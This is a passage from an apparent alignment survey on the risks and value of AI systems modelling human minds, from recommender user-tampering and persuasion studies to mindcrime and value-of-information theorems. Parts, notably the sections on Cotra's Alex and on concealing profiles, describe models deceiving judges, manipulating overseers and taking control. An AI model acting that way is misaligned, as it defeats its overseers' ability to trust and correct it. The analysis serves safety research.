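The argument also applies to anything else people would object to a machine doing, such as hiding its activity or breaking into secure systems. A good psychological model makes such acts easier because the machine can use it to infer what people will overlook and how they will react. Kumar and Garrabrant add that human modelling is "very close to human manipulation in design space".

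Suppose the genie can predict both how long a seal will last and whether the engineer will approve it. Its job is to rank designs by the first prediction. If it ranks them by the second, it will search for whatever she will approve, whether or not the seal lasts. The two programs could differ by a single variable name, so they are close together in design space, an imaginary map of all possible systems arranged by similarity, and a small error could turn one into the other. A machine that cannot predict her approval would need a much larger change before it could rank designs that way.

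A commenter on the essay thought this was close to magical thinking. The commenter imagined a police data scientist who wants to use logistic regression, a simple statistical formula, to predict which crimes detectives will solve. Nobody would object that the formula is too close to a program for committing the perfect crime. This is a fair warning against treating every statistic about people as dangerous. The formula doesn't choose actions by itself, but a system that planned burglaries could use it to rank them by the chance of getting away with them. How close a model of people is to manipulation therefore depends on whether it is connected to a system that searches for plans.

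Garrabrant later changed what he meant by closeness. In his 2021 discussion with Shah, he said it mattered more whether overseers could tell two kinds of behaviour apart than how easily one might turn into the other. He thought that with perhaps twenty years of serious effort, overseers might learn to distinguish a system thinking about physics from one thinking about people. He saw no hope of their distinguishing a system that thinks about people to manipulate them from one that does so for legitimate reasons. He therefore argued that overseers should forbid all thought about people, because they might be able to tell when a system broke that rule. Garrabrant considered this his strongest reason and noted that the 2019 essay had left it out.

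This version of the argument depends on a forecast about the tools for inspecting AI systems, rather than on a map of possible systems. Shah was much more hopeful about those tools, though he agreed that oversight becomes harder when the permitted behaviour is close to manipulation. Avoiding human models also makes oversight harder. A system would learn too much about people from feedback on its reasoning, so its overseers could judge only its results. It would then have to develop its own way of reasoning, which might be alien and hard to follow. Garrabrant accepted that this was a serious risk and was not sure whether it was larger than the risk of using human models, so he wanted researchers to study both. Shah guessed that the approach with human oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to work.

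### Influence without a model of minds

The restriction protects people less if a machine can manipulate them without a model of minds. A system can learn to influence people by trial and error, so the safety argument Shah described is only partly right. According to that argument, a system that knows nothing about people couldn't successfully turn against them, because it would have to predict what they would do.

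Suppose a news recommender shows someone ten stories, and she clicks on half of the moderate ones. She clicks on only 40% of inflammatory stories, but after seeing three of them she is angry enough to click on 70% of partisan stories. Ten moderate stories get 5 clicks on average, while three inflammatory stories followed by seven partisan ones get 6.1. The recommender can find the second sequence by trying many sequences and counting clicks, even if it has no variable for anger.

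Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh showed this happening in simulation in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021). Their recommender used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each action by trial and error. It consistently learned to polarise simulated users with its early recommendations, then succeed more often with later ones that catered to the polarisation.

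A system trained for long-run reward has an obvious incentive to change its users. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike found that systems trained only for immediate results can also end up changing them. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when a learning system changes the data it will later receive, as a recommender does when its choices affect what users like or which users come back. The researchers first used a game in which one action gives more reward now and the other raises the reward in the next round. A learner that maximizes only the current round's reward should choose the first. But when they added population-based training, which repeatedly replaces the worst-performing copies of a learner with copies of the best, learners could come to choose the second, because copies that happened to improve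 their own later rounds scored better and spread. In a simulated recommender that learned to predict clicks, the same procedure increased the shift in its users.

The researchers wrote the simulated users' reactions themselves, so the results establish only that feedback can be enough. Later work on language models trained on user ratings raises the same concern. In all these cases the system needs many chances to experiment. A machine trying to deceive its overseers might get only one chance, in a situation unlike any it had met, and a model of how people form beliefs would help it far more then. Keeping minds out of the model should therefore reduce the risk of planned deception more than the risk of gradual influence. The builders would have to control gradual influence by limiting how much the machine can experiment on people.

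In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Using information about the person to personalise the conversation added less than one percentage point to the average change in opinion, which was around ten points for the strongest models. Extra training for persuasion and changes to the instructions made much more difference, increasing the effect by up to 51% and 27% respectively. The most effective instruction was to use plenty of facts and evidence. Models that made more checkable claims in a conversation tended to persuade more, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

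Francesco Salvi and colleagues found a larger benefit from personal information in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025). In their study, 900 people held short online debates against either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 was given basic facts about its opponent, such as age, education and political affiliation, it was more persuasive than a human debater in 64% of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. Without those facts it did about as well as a human. Hackenburg's experiments were much larger and covered many more models, so a small average benefit is probably the better estimate for political conversation. AI persuasion has since become stronger. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI systems beat debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real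 donations.

If persuasion depends mostly on general skill and a large supply of claims, as these findings suggest, deleting the machine's record of the engineer would protect her only a little. A genie with unlimited knowledge of polymers could make more technical claims about a seal than she could check. But none of these experiments tested a system that doesn't model people. The language models had learned from vast amounts of human writing, and even without a personal profile they could respond to what each participant said. Knowing the individual seems to add little once a system has a rich general model of people, but how persuasive a system would be without that general model is still unknown.

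### Bugs and threats

Even developers with a correct theory of safe AI might implement it badly. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that the consequences would then depend on what the system knows. If a mistake left it maximising some objective without limit, or if someone got a plus or minus sign wrong, it would be better for the objective to concern something abstract, such as solving puzzles, than what people value. In the Alignment Newsletter's examples, a faulty system without a human model might fill the world with paperclips and cause human extinction because people are in the way, while one with a human model might maximise human suffering or make people answer email all day.

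In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI described a bug that reversed the sign of the reward while they were training a language model to write text that human raters would like. Reversing the reward alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed a second term in the objective, so the text stayed fluent. The raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low scores, and the model learned to write nothing else. In a system rewarded for solving puzzles, the same bug would probably only have made the system bad at puzzles.

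The argument concerns how bad the worst outcomes could be. It is no reason to expect fewer bugs in a machine without human models, and such a machine might have more accidents because it cannot foresee what people would mind. Someone who thinks suffering on a vast scale would be much worse than extinction may find it worthwhile to accept more accidents in return for a lower risk of such suffering, but there is little reason to make that trade if one thinks extinction is about as bad as things can get.

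Third parties could also exploit a system's knowledge of what people value. If the system represents those values accurately and works to satisfy them, someone can try to control it by threatening what people value. A pocket calculator can't be extorted this way because it does neither. Kumar and Garrabrant treat this as a problem of inadequate security, which could arise even if the system's goals were correct. The argument is weaker for a behaviourist genie, which doesn't try to satisfy human values in general, although an extortionist could still threaten its operators, who do care about people. The restriction on modelling minds matters more here for threats that the machine works out for itself.

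### Distant superintelligences and inner agents

A machine could arrive at such a threat by reasoning about beings it has never met, such as the hostile aliens in Yudkowsky's story. In Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences*, the imagined being wants only paperclips, and the AI concludes that it must adopt the same goal and hide the change from its programmers. Alternatively, the AI's model of a superintelligence might be detailed enough to act as a superintelligence itself and influence the world through the machine running it.

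Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* describes how a distant superintelligence could influence a machine without threatening it. Suppose the machine's goal refers to whoever causes the keystrokes it receives, by which its makers mean themselves. The superintelligence could run many simulations of similar machines, so that this one can't tell whether it is simulated. If there were 999 simulated machines for each real one, and the machine thought it was equally likely to be any of them, it would assign a 99.9% probability to the superintelligence causing its keystrokes. It might then serve the superintelligence while following its goal exactly as written.

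A commenter on Arbital found the worry about simulating a hostile superintelligence unconvincing, arguing that it would arise only if human research were so slow that speculating about aliens became the best route to powerful AI. The commenter added that a machine with that much computing power would also be thinking about how to think, so its makers would already have to ensure that it judged its own robustness correctly. The reply was that a genie may have far more power than its limited goals allow it to use. A hostile mind inside it would not have those limits, so it could be very dangerous even if it were smaller than the genie.

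In 2016, Christiano described a related danger for a system that only predicts what people do. Such a system considers many possible explanations of its data, including that intelligent beings elsewhere are broadcasting the data in case a predictor is simulating them. If the predictor took this explanation seriously, the beings could influence our world by inserting well-timed "mistakes" into its predictions. Cohen and Hutter object in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that a simpler explanation will always be available. The predictor can suppose that its data come directly from whatever range of worlds the beings would choose from, with no beings involved. Including the beings makes the explanation longer, because they would still have to pick out the right world and the right place in it.

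This is a good objection where a system strongly prefers simple explanations, but it is less useful against a machine that deliberately considers who might be simulating it. Still, builders don't need a strong argument for excluding distant minds, because the exclusion should do little to limit the system, if it can be made to last. According to Arbital, no known task would require a genie to think about distant minds, and since there are no visible aliens, removing the subject might leave the rest of the machine's world model intact.

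A system that predicts nearby people could also create a hostile mind. People choose actions by reasoning about consequences, so when the system searches for a program that predicts them well, the candidates include programs that reason the same way. It might select one with goals of its own. Kumar and Garrabrant include this among their reasons for avoiding human models, but they think such models increase the risk only slightly.

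Cohen and Hutter dispute an argument of this type that they attribute to Yudkowsky. Accurate prediction sometimes requires choosing what to think about, so a predictor might contain a part that makes those choices to improve its accuracy. That part might then realise that controlling the world's resources would let it predict better. Cohen and Hutter reply that the part would first have to believe that its choices affect the outside world. All its past choices have affected only a computation that ends when the prediction is ready. A model in which they affect nothing else fits that experience and is simpler than one that also includes their effects on the hardware and, through it, the rest of the planet. The part would therefore have no reason to try to influence the outside world.

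The reply applies best to a system that only imitates people. A genie's plans are meant to affect the world, so a human model used in its planning would have evidence that the model's own choices affect the world. The simpler belief would no longer fit that evidence.

### Mindcrime

Mindcrime, unlike the harms discussed so far, would happen inside the machine, to the minds it simulates. A machine that has to predict people accurately, or find an action that will get a particular response from them, has an instrumental incentive to model them in more detail. According to Arbital, a model can pose a moral problem even if it isn't the same person as the original and doesn't have the same experiences.

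The number of simulated minds could be very large. Suppose a machine is choosing among 1,000 wordings of a message to 50 employees and considers 20 moods that each reader might be in, which makes a million forecasts. If it ran a separate detailed simulation for each, it might create and delete a million short-lived minds to write one email. Arbital points out that nothing limits an AI to one model per living human, and that the result could be orders of magnitude worse than the Holocaust.

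A capable machine might instead treat the 20 moods together as a probability distribution, without computing any exact person in any one mood. Arbital accepts that an AI advanced enough to understand human intelligence in detail would usually be advanced enough to avoid brute-force simulation. But some existing algorithms, such as particle filters, run many simulated versions of a system. Even an efficient model might carry out enough of the same computations as a person to be conscious, and nobody knows which computations would be enough. A commenter, Alexei Andreev, suspected that any large enough computation would create sentient life by accident, in which case restricting models of minds would not prevent mindcrime.

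Testing each model separately would be less restrictive. In *Nonperson Predicates*, Yudkowsky proposed a test that either establishes that a program is not a person or leaves the question open. The test may fail to clear any number of harmless programs, but it must never clear a person. It must also clear some programs to be useful, because the machine still needs a way to model people. Clearing whole categories of programs is risky too. According to Arbital, even a simulation of gravity could contain a mind, because a big enough gravitational system could encode a computer that runs one. Bogdan Butnaru added in a comment that a thorough enough analysis of a program might itself create a person.

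The builders also can't safely ask a powerful AI to work out which programs are conscious, because it might simulate conscious beings to find the answer. Arbital lists other responses, such as storing simulated people instead of deleting them, or accepting the harm in the early stages because so much more is at stake later. Under behaviourism, the builders need to be right only about the class of models the AI is allowed to use, so they don't have to judge programs one at a time or answer the general question of consciousness.

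### Christiano's objection

In his comment on Arbital, Christiano also explained why he doubted that the restriction would make the problem much easier. He found it hard to imagine that AI control could be more or less solved and then fail because the AI started to think about people. He called such a failure a "super scary bug", a sign of something deeply wrong that would sooner or later cause trouble in some other way. If a genie would manipulate its users as soon as it understood them, its goals are already bad, and keeping it ignorant doesn't fix them.

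The objection doesn't apply to mindcrime. A machine with exactly the right goals and perfect obedience could still create a suffering person while trying to predict someone, if neither it nor its makers could identify which computations are conscious. The audit argument also partly holds, since a system can produce designs that look better than they are even if deception isn't one of its goals.

The best reply on manipulation and bugs is that the restriction gives builders a second safeguard when they can't be sure the first has worked. Kumar and Garrabrant want every system close to the intended design to be safe, because builders who are confused or make mistakes may end up with one of those instead. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a genie's goals contain a serious flaw. If a flawed genie would cause a disaster 80% of the time with a full model of people and 30% of the time without one,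 the restriction lowers the overall risk from 4% to 1.5%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Christiano's view implies that the second percentage would be close to the first, because the flaw will "probably bite you one way or another". Builders also have time to find a flaw if it stays harmless while the machine knows little about people.

How much time they would have depends on how capable the machine is. In 2021 Shah mostly accepted that, for a system only somewhat more intelligent than humans, working on science without thinking about people would be safer. For far more intelligent systems, he was much more worried about this approach than about human oversight. If such a system had goals, it would probably seek more resources. That would give it a reason to learn about the outside world and the people in it, and it might learn very quickly. Garrabrant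 agreed that nobody should rely on the restriction forever.

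## Why a capable optimiser gains from modelling minds

Christiano expected that nobody would accept the loss of usefulness that the restriction brings. How large that loss is depends on what a machine gains by modelling minds, and a general argument suggests that a capable optimiser nearly always gains something. The argument has four premises:

- Success at the task depends on what people do.
- What people do depends on their mental states.
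- Learning a fact that bears on a decision never lowers expected success, provided that learning it is free.
- Planning, or training, favours whatever raises success.

Even the pump seal fits this pattern to some degree. It has to survive hot brine, but the engineer also has to order it and fitters have to install it properly, and what they do depends partly on what they believe about it. According to a contribution to the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a machine that makes simple predictions without modelling other agents treats their effects on what happens next as noise, and modelling those agents explicitly turns some of that noise into structure.

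### What an attitude is worth

The premise about free information can be proved, and the example of the supervisor illustrates the proof. She is equally likely to be trusting or wary, and she approves a request with probability 0.9 if trusting and 0.3 if wary. Suppose the machine can choose plan A, which is worth 10 if she approves and nothing if she refuses, or plan B, which is worth 5 and needs no approval.

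A machine that knows nothing about her expects 6 from plan A, so it chooses A. If it first learns that she is trusting, it still chooses A and expects 9. If it learns that she is wary, it chooses B and gets 5, because A would yield only 3 on average. The average of 9 and 5 is 7, so learning her attitude raises the expected result by 1. This gain is the value of information, which is how much better an agent can expect to do if it learns a fact before it decides.

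If plan B yielded only 2, the machine would do best to choose A whatever her attitude. The expected value would be 6 with or without knowledge of her attitude, so that knowledge would be worth nothing. It helps only when B yields between 3 and 9. It is worth most, 1.5, when B yields 6, because both plans then have the same expected value for a machine that lacks it.

The statistician I. J. Good published a general proof in 1967. Let U(a) be the payoff of an action a, and let x be whatever the agent might learn. Once the agent knows x, it picks the action with the highest expected payoff given x, so it expects at least as much as it would from any particular action a:

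max over b of E[U(b) | x] ≥ E[U(a) | x]

This holds for every x, so it also holds on average. The average of the left side is the agent's expected utility if it learns x before choosing. The average of the right side is E[U(a)], its expected utility if it commits to a without learning anything. Since a could be any action, including the best uninformed choice, learning first is never worse on average. The two averages are equal only if one action is best whatever the agent learns.

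The proof assumes that learning x changes only what the agent knows, which can be false when x is a fact about a person. Suppose the supervisor discovers that the machine has built a profile of her, and her chance of approving falls by 0.2 whether she is trusting or wary. The machine's expected payoff is then 7 with a trusting supervisor, and with a wary one it chooses plan B and gets 5. The average is 6, so the machine no longer gains anything from the profile. It would have as much reason to hide the profile as to do without it.

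An agent must also correctly use what it learns. Suppose the machine has a test of her attitude that is right 60% of the time, but treats the result as certain. It chooses A after a "trusting" result and B after a "wary" one, and expects 5.8, less than it would get by ignoring the test. A machine that applied Bayes' rule would still choose A after a "wary" result, because A would remain slightly better, and would lose nothing. The philosopher Lara Buchak has described another exception, in which an agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes can reasonably turn down free evidence because it might be misleading.

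These exceptions matter less as a machine becomes more capable, since it should make fewer mistakes with evidence and conceal its profiles better. The theorem also measures success only by the machine's own payoffs, so the machine still receives its payoff of 10 if the supervisor approves plan A when plan A is bad.

### Wanting to know and being selected for knowing

A planning agent could do this calculation itself. It would notice that her attitude affects its payoff and try to find out what that attitude is, perhaps by reading her old emails. This incentive is instrumental, because learning about her helps the agent achieve another goal.

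Training can produce the same knowledge in a system that has no goals. Suppose 1 in every 100 variants of a program happens to track whether the supervisor is trusting, and so earns 7 points a round while the others earn 6. If each round copies the variants in proportion to their points, those that track her attitude are a majority after 30 rounds, without having any goal of understanding her. This tendency of training to keep whatever scores well is called selection pressure. Gradient descent adjusts one network rather than copying many, but it also moves towards whatever scores better.

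An AI's incentive to model people and its ability to do so call for different remedies. If the builders give a planning agent a goal that doesn't depend on its supervisor, they remove its incentive to learn about her, but not any ability to model people that it has already gained from training. A network that scored well in training by tracking people's attitudes will still be able to track them when someone asks it about hydraulics.

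Writers on the subject often use "incentive" for both. When Shah and Garrabrant discussed human modelling in 2021, Shah said that whether a training method gives a system an incentive to model humans depends on what "incentive" means. Garrabrant found the word distracting and preferred to ask whether the system models humans at all.

### Diagrams of incentives

The supervisor example needed exact payoffs and probabilities, which builders will rarely have. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) shows how much builders can work out from the causal structure alone. It uses causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. A square stands for the agent's decision, a diamond for its payoff (the "utility") and circles for everything else. An arrow from a variable into the square means that the agent can see that variable before it decides.

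In the supervisor's diagram, one arrow runs from her attitude to the answer she would give to plan A, and another runs from that answer to the payoff. A third runs from the machine's choice of plan to the payoff. If the machine keeps a record of her past answers, the diagram also has arrows from her attitude to the record and from the record to the choice.

To test whether a variable could have positive value of information, the builder adds an arrow from it to the decision, as if the agent could see it. The builder then checks whether the variable could still carry information about the payoff once the decision and everything else the agent sees are known. Information passes along a chain of arrows, and between two effects of a common cause, unless the agent already knows the middle variable. Where two arrows point into the same variable, information passes between their sources only if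 the agent knows that variable or one of its effects.

Everitt and colleagues proved that no test using only the diagram can do better. If every path is blocked, the variable is worthless to the agent whatever the numbers. If a path is open, the variable is valuable for at least some numbers that fit the diagram. The test covers only a single decision and variables that the decision doesn't affect.

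The supervisor's attitude passes the test because the path from attitude to answer to payoff is open. Her past answers lie on a different path, so knowing them doesn't block this one. If the machine could ask her about plan A before committing itself, knowing her answer would block the path, and knowing her attitude would have no further value. The machine would also do better, because it would choose A when she said yes and B when she said no, for an expected payoff of 8.

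An example in *Agent Incentives* suggests that hiding one piece of information from a machine can make another more valuable to it, which complicates efforts to keep the machine ignorant. In the example, a university predicts applicants' grades. In the diagram, an applicant's race affects which school they attend, and the school affects the quality of their education and so their grades. A predictor that sees the school gains nothing from knowing the applicant's race. If the university hides the school, however, race may become useful because it now carries information that the predictor lacks. Deleting the supervisor's past answers would similarly make her attitude more valuable to the machine.

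The diagrams also show where an agent might gain by changing a variable. Everitt and colleagues call this an instrumental control incentive, and it can arise whenever arrows lead from the decision through the variable to the payoff. For example, a recommender that maximises clicks can have an incentive to influence its users' opinions. If the machine writes a covering note with each plan, it can likewise have an incentive to influence the supervisor's mood, because her mood after reading the note affects her answer. Her attitude beforehand also affects her answer, so it is worth knowing.

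The diagrams cannot show how strong an incentive is. The supervisor's diagram is the same whether plan B scores 5 or 2, but her attitude is worth 1 in one case and nothing in the other. The builder also has to know the causal arrows already, and diagrams of this kind are poorly suited to causal relations that change over time.

### What general competence requires

Value of information shows that a model of people can help, but leaves open whether a machine might become very capable without one. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can come from a system that just reacts to what it senses. Those who disagree have often cited the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970. The theorem shows only that an optimal controller can be a fixed rule that assigns an action to each state, possibly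 the same action to all of them, but people usually take it to mean that any good controller of a system must contain a model of it.

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a stronger result in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They consider an agent that is told of a change to its environment, such as one variable being fixed at a particular value, and then makes a decision. The agent has to choose well after every such change and every random mixture of changes, without retraining. For almost all decision tasks of this kind, an observer who saw only the agent's best choices could reconstruct the causes of its payoff and their probabilities, including causes the agent never observes. If the agent's choices are slightly worse than the best, the observer can still recover an approximate model, with errors roughly proportional to the shortfall.

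The method is to find the point at which the machine's choice changes. Suppose someone tells the machine that the supervisor is wary, but that her manager will approve the plan on her behalf with probability r. Plan A now yields 3 + 7r on average, so the machine should switch from B to A when r passes 2/7. An observer who sees it switch there can work backwards and find that a wary supervisor approves 30% of the time. The machine acts on that fact whether or not anything inside it is labelled as the supervisor's approval rate.

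In this example, the theorem assumes that the machine responds correctly when someone tells it that her attitude has changed. If it only had to handle interventions by her manager, its choices would reveal the average approval rate of 0.6 and nothing about attitudes. However, Richens and Everitt require the list of variables to include every common cause. If her attitude affects both her approvals and whether she keeps backups, and both affect the payoff, then the list must include her attitude or an equivalent variable. They compare such an agent to a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all received an unfamiliar treatment, and who needs to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. A machine that has to keep working after a scandal has made a whole office wary would need similar knowledge of the staff.

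The proof leaves out tasks in which the agent's decision changes the environment, although Richens and Everitt expect it to extend to them. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) covers such tasks but requires a different kind of generality. The agent must achieve many goals in one fixed environment, each a sequence of steps. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can see which one it is in and get from any state to any other. Its success rate on each goal only has to be at least some fixed fraction of the best possible agent's.

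Suppose a supervisor approves every request with probability 0.6, and someone offers the agent a choice of two goals for the next ten requests. It can aim for at most k approvals or for more than k, and its first action commits it to one of them. A good agent should aim for more than k when k is 5, which succeeds 63% of the time, and for at most k when k is 6, which succeeds 62% of the time. The switch reveals that the approval rate is close to 6 in 10. Longer goals reveal it more precisely. If P is the true probability of some outcome, n the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and δ its failure rate compared with the best agent, then the error in the observer's estimate is at most

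√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

When P is 0.6, goals of 49 steps bring the error down to 0.1 for a perfect agent. An agent that succeeds half as often as the best agent needs goals of 97 steps to reach the same error. Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents trained in a random artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. Those agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the average error still fell as the goals got longer, at about the rate the theorem gives.

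This result has two limits that matter for a behaviourist genie. First, an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes doesn't need a world model in this sense, and Richens and colleagues prove that nobody could recover one from its choices. Second, the guarantee is weak for rare events. If an outcome has a probability of 0.001, the error bound for a perfect agent with 49-step goals is about 0.006, six times the probability itself. The agent might therefore know little about how people react in unusual situations, such as when they first suspect that a machine is deceiving them. These reactions matter most to someone worried about manipulation, but the theorem doesn't establish whether the agent can predict them.

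The assumption that the agent sees everything is a more serious obstacle to applying the theorem to minds, because nobody can see the supervisor's attitude. Cifuentes (2026) removes this assumption in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. He also extends the result to agents that act partly at random, so an agent can't avoid learning about its environment by randomising its actions, as long as its failure rate is below one half.

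In another extension, Cifuentes shows that simpler goals are enough. An agent offered a choice between two approvals in a row and a single refusal should choose the refusal, because two approvals have a probability of 0.36 and a refusal has a probability of 0.4. It should choose three approvals in a row over two refusals in a row. These two choices are enough to place the approval rate between 0.57 and 0.62.

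The extension to hidden states requires goals that refer to the hidden states themselves, a condition that a genie's builders might use. An agent can achieve such a goal without knowing that it has. "Make the supervisor trust the machine" is a goal of this kind, while "get the supervisor's signature" refers only to something the machine can observe. Cifuentes points out that if all goals concern observations, an agent may be optimal without knowing the underlying world, and he leaves open how much it would have to know. He adds that the result might also fail if the agent had to achieve its goals quickly.

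These theorems make it hard to see how an agent could pursue long and varied goals that depend on people without predicting fairly accurately how people will respond, though they don't prove that a general agent must represent beliefs and wishes. Cifuentes's theorem would not strictly apply to a genie given only observable goals. But predictions about a long enough sequence of signatures can contain all the information in a probability of trust, as the supervisor's two sets of update rules showed.

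### The judge in the training process

Ajeya Cotra's 2022 essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* gives a reason to expect even a machine designing polymers to learn how people respond, if people decide its reward. The essay describes a fictional company that trains a model called Alex to do scientific research. Alex first learns to predict text, video and other data, then to imitate what people do at a computer, and finally to earn reward on a wide range of difficult tasks. People set much of the reward by judging Alex's work, though they can leave some of it to automatic measures such as the score in a game.

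The pressure to model minds begins when a system is trained to predict text. A system can become fairly good at predicting many kinds of text from crude statistics, and very good at predicting one narrow kind, such as Cotra's example of *New York Times* wedding announcements, by memorising examples. To predict many kinds very accurately, it needs principles that apply across them, and Cotra includes "intuitive psychology" among these.

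Human judgement adds a more specific pressure to model minds. Suppose a system knows the right answer to each of 100 questions, and the judge is mistaken about five of them. Truthful answers score 95, while answers that match the judge's beliefs score 100. If the company hires more careful judges who are mistaken about only one question, truthful answers score 99. The system still gains by modelling the judge, but it now needs a better model to work out which question to lie about. Cotra similarly expects that penalties for bad behaviour would lead Alex to work out when it was likely to be caught. Honesty could at best match this strategy's score, and only if the system never saw a chance during training to score higher by deceiving the judge.

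Alex could also earn higher ratings without exploiting judges' factual mistakes. It could seem more hardworking or ethical than it is, or seem to share the judge's politics. It could also improve what judges notice at the expense of what they don't, such as by making a supply chain cheaper to run day to day but less able to withstand a rare crisis. Cotra expects Alex to understand its judges at least as well as a law firm associate understands that drinking with colleagues after work affects the chance of promotion.

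Her larger conclusion, that such a model would probably end up taking control from people, rests on three assumptions: the company races to build the most powerful model it can, this style of training is enough to produce one, and the company takes only obvious safety measures. She makes the first and third assumptions to keep the analysis clear, and doesn't claim that either is true. The narrower claim about modelling the judge requires only that people's verdicts affect the reward and that training is good at finding what raises it.

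Some of the people Cotra spoke to thought that honesty or obedience might be a simpler strategy for a system to learn than deception. She wasn't persuaded, and even if they were right, it would do little to help developers build a behaviourist genie. Training on human feedback would still favour modelling people, because an honest assistant also does better if it understands what people mean and what they have overlooked, though it would use that understanding differently from a deceptive one.

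Richens and Everitt point out that an agent can't learn a causal model, however useful it would be, if its training data don't contain enough information to identify one. Systems that learn from human writing probably have enough data, and researchers have looked inside them for models of people.

### When the gain is small

People hardly matter in some tasks. Shah's example was AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which already did this better than people could, without modelling them. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), a world model need only capture the properties that matter for its purpose. If laboratory instruments measured how long a seal lasts and the genie's reward depended only on that measurement, the genie would have little reason to learn about the engineer, either to do the task or to earn its reward.

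How far this extends is less clear. Shah doubted that anyone could train a system to reason well about science in general without letting it learn from people how to reason, because the alternative would resemble repeating evolution. Garrabrant thought builders could directly specify some of what they know about good decisions. If Shah is right, a general scientific system would take in information about people through its training, even if its tasks have nothing to do with them.

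People's actions may also depend very little on their mental states. If the supervisor has to approve every plan that passes a written checklist, the machine can predict her decision from the checklist without modelling her attitude. An organisation that wanted to use a behaviourist genie could introduce more rules like this, though it would lose whatever her judgement had contributed.

Even where her attitude matters, simple statistics can provide most of the benefit. The machine's expected payoff in the choice between plans A and B, with B paying 5, rises quickly with the number of her past answers on record:

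| What the machine knows before choosing | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Nothing about her | 6 |
| One past answer | 6.5 |
| Three past answers | 6.73 |
| Ten past answers | 6.96 |
| Her attitude | 7 |

After ten answers, learning her attitude for certain would add only about 0.04. If building and running a model of her used up more than that gain, the model wouldn't be worth having for that decision, because Good's theorem covers only free information. The behaviourist design does best in a case like this, with a familiar person, a stable situation and the same kind of request each time.

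Simple statistics lose their advantage when something changes. Suppose the supervisor has approved ten requests in a row, and then a failed seal makes her wary overnight. A machine that relies on the full tally would switch to plan B only after seven refusals in a row, losing 2 on average each time it chose A in the meantime. A machine with an accurate model of how a failed seal affects trust could switch at once. The builders could drop old answers from the tally, but it would then be less accurate whenever nothing had changed.

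The other difficulty is that the machine has no record of a new supervisor's answers. A machine with a general understanding of people might infer her attitude from the way she writes. Perfect knowledge would be worth 1 for the first request to each new supervisor, so it could be worth up to 1,000 across 1,000 supervisors. The machine would do most of the work of acquiring that general understanding only once, so even a model that takes a lot of work to build can be worthwhile for a system that deals with many people.

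A deeper model isn't always better, though. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) ranks agents by how many layers of reasoning they use about a partner. An agent of order 0 treats its partner as part of the environment, an agent of order 1 predicts a partner of order 0, and so on. Agents are more likely to coordinate when their orders differ by one. Two people who meet in a corridor can fail to coordinate when each assumes the other will walk straight on, so both step to the same side. Extra depth helps only if it suits how the partner thinks. The paper's solution is for an agent to estimate its partner's order, which takes still more modelling.

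Shah said that, on a broad enough definition, there is always some incentive to model humans, because a system needs some information about what people want in order to do anything they like. The engineer's order for a seal already provides some of this information. The genie would benefit from also knowing whether "hot" means 60 degrees or 90, and it could find out by asking her. A system that has to persuade her to buy the seal would benefit from knowing much more, including what she fears and whose advice she trusts, and she is unlikely to tell it everything it could use.

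## Models of people found in trained systems

Cotra's essay and the theorems about capable agents give reasons to expect trained systems to model people, and researchers have examined real systems, mostly language models, to see whether they do. The expectation contains three claims that need separate evidence. The first is that trained networks contain models of people, and there is good evidence for it. The second is that training by reward strengthens those models or a network's use of them, and there is some evidence that it strengthens their use. The third is that systems seek knowledge of people as a means to some other goal, and there is very little evidence that any system has done so.

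### Theory-of-mind tests

Psychologists use false-belief tasks to find out whether a child can keep track of what someone else believes. The child watches a character put an object somewhere and leave the room. Someone else then moves the object. A child who understands the character's mistake will expect her to look where she left it. According to the review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), Michal Kosinski gave language models forty such tasks, newly written so that the models could not have memorised them. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do.

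Tomer Ullman objected that trivial changes to the tasks break this performance. In one standard task, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly believes that it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the character could see the popcorn. In many altered tasks like this one, GPT-3.5 answered as if the character still had the false belief. It may have learned which answers usually go with such stories, just as sceptics said that chimpanzees might be responding to familiar cues.

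Newer models do better, but the objection still partly holds. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the strongest models match people on many theory-of-mind tests but still make mistakes after simple changes to the format. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière and Jones (2026) followed the Olmo2 and Pythia model families through training. The models generally learned to track where things were before they learned to track who believed what. But using a verb like "thinks" in the question made them more likely to attribute a false belief, even to a character who knew the truth. They could have learned this from text, since writers often say that someone "thinks" something when she is wrong.

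A model that correctly answers questions about a character's beliefs may still not act on such knowledge. *BASIS* (2026) tested whether models could help users who had mistaken beliefs about their problem. The models generally gave better help when they had to consider the user's mental state explicitly. When simply asked for a solution, they did not reliably show what they could infer. An auditor who watched only a system's ordinary behaviour might therefore underestimate what it can work out about people.

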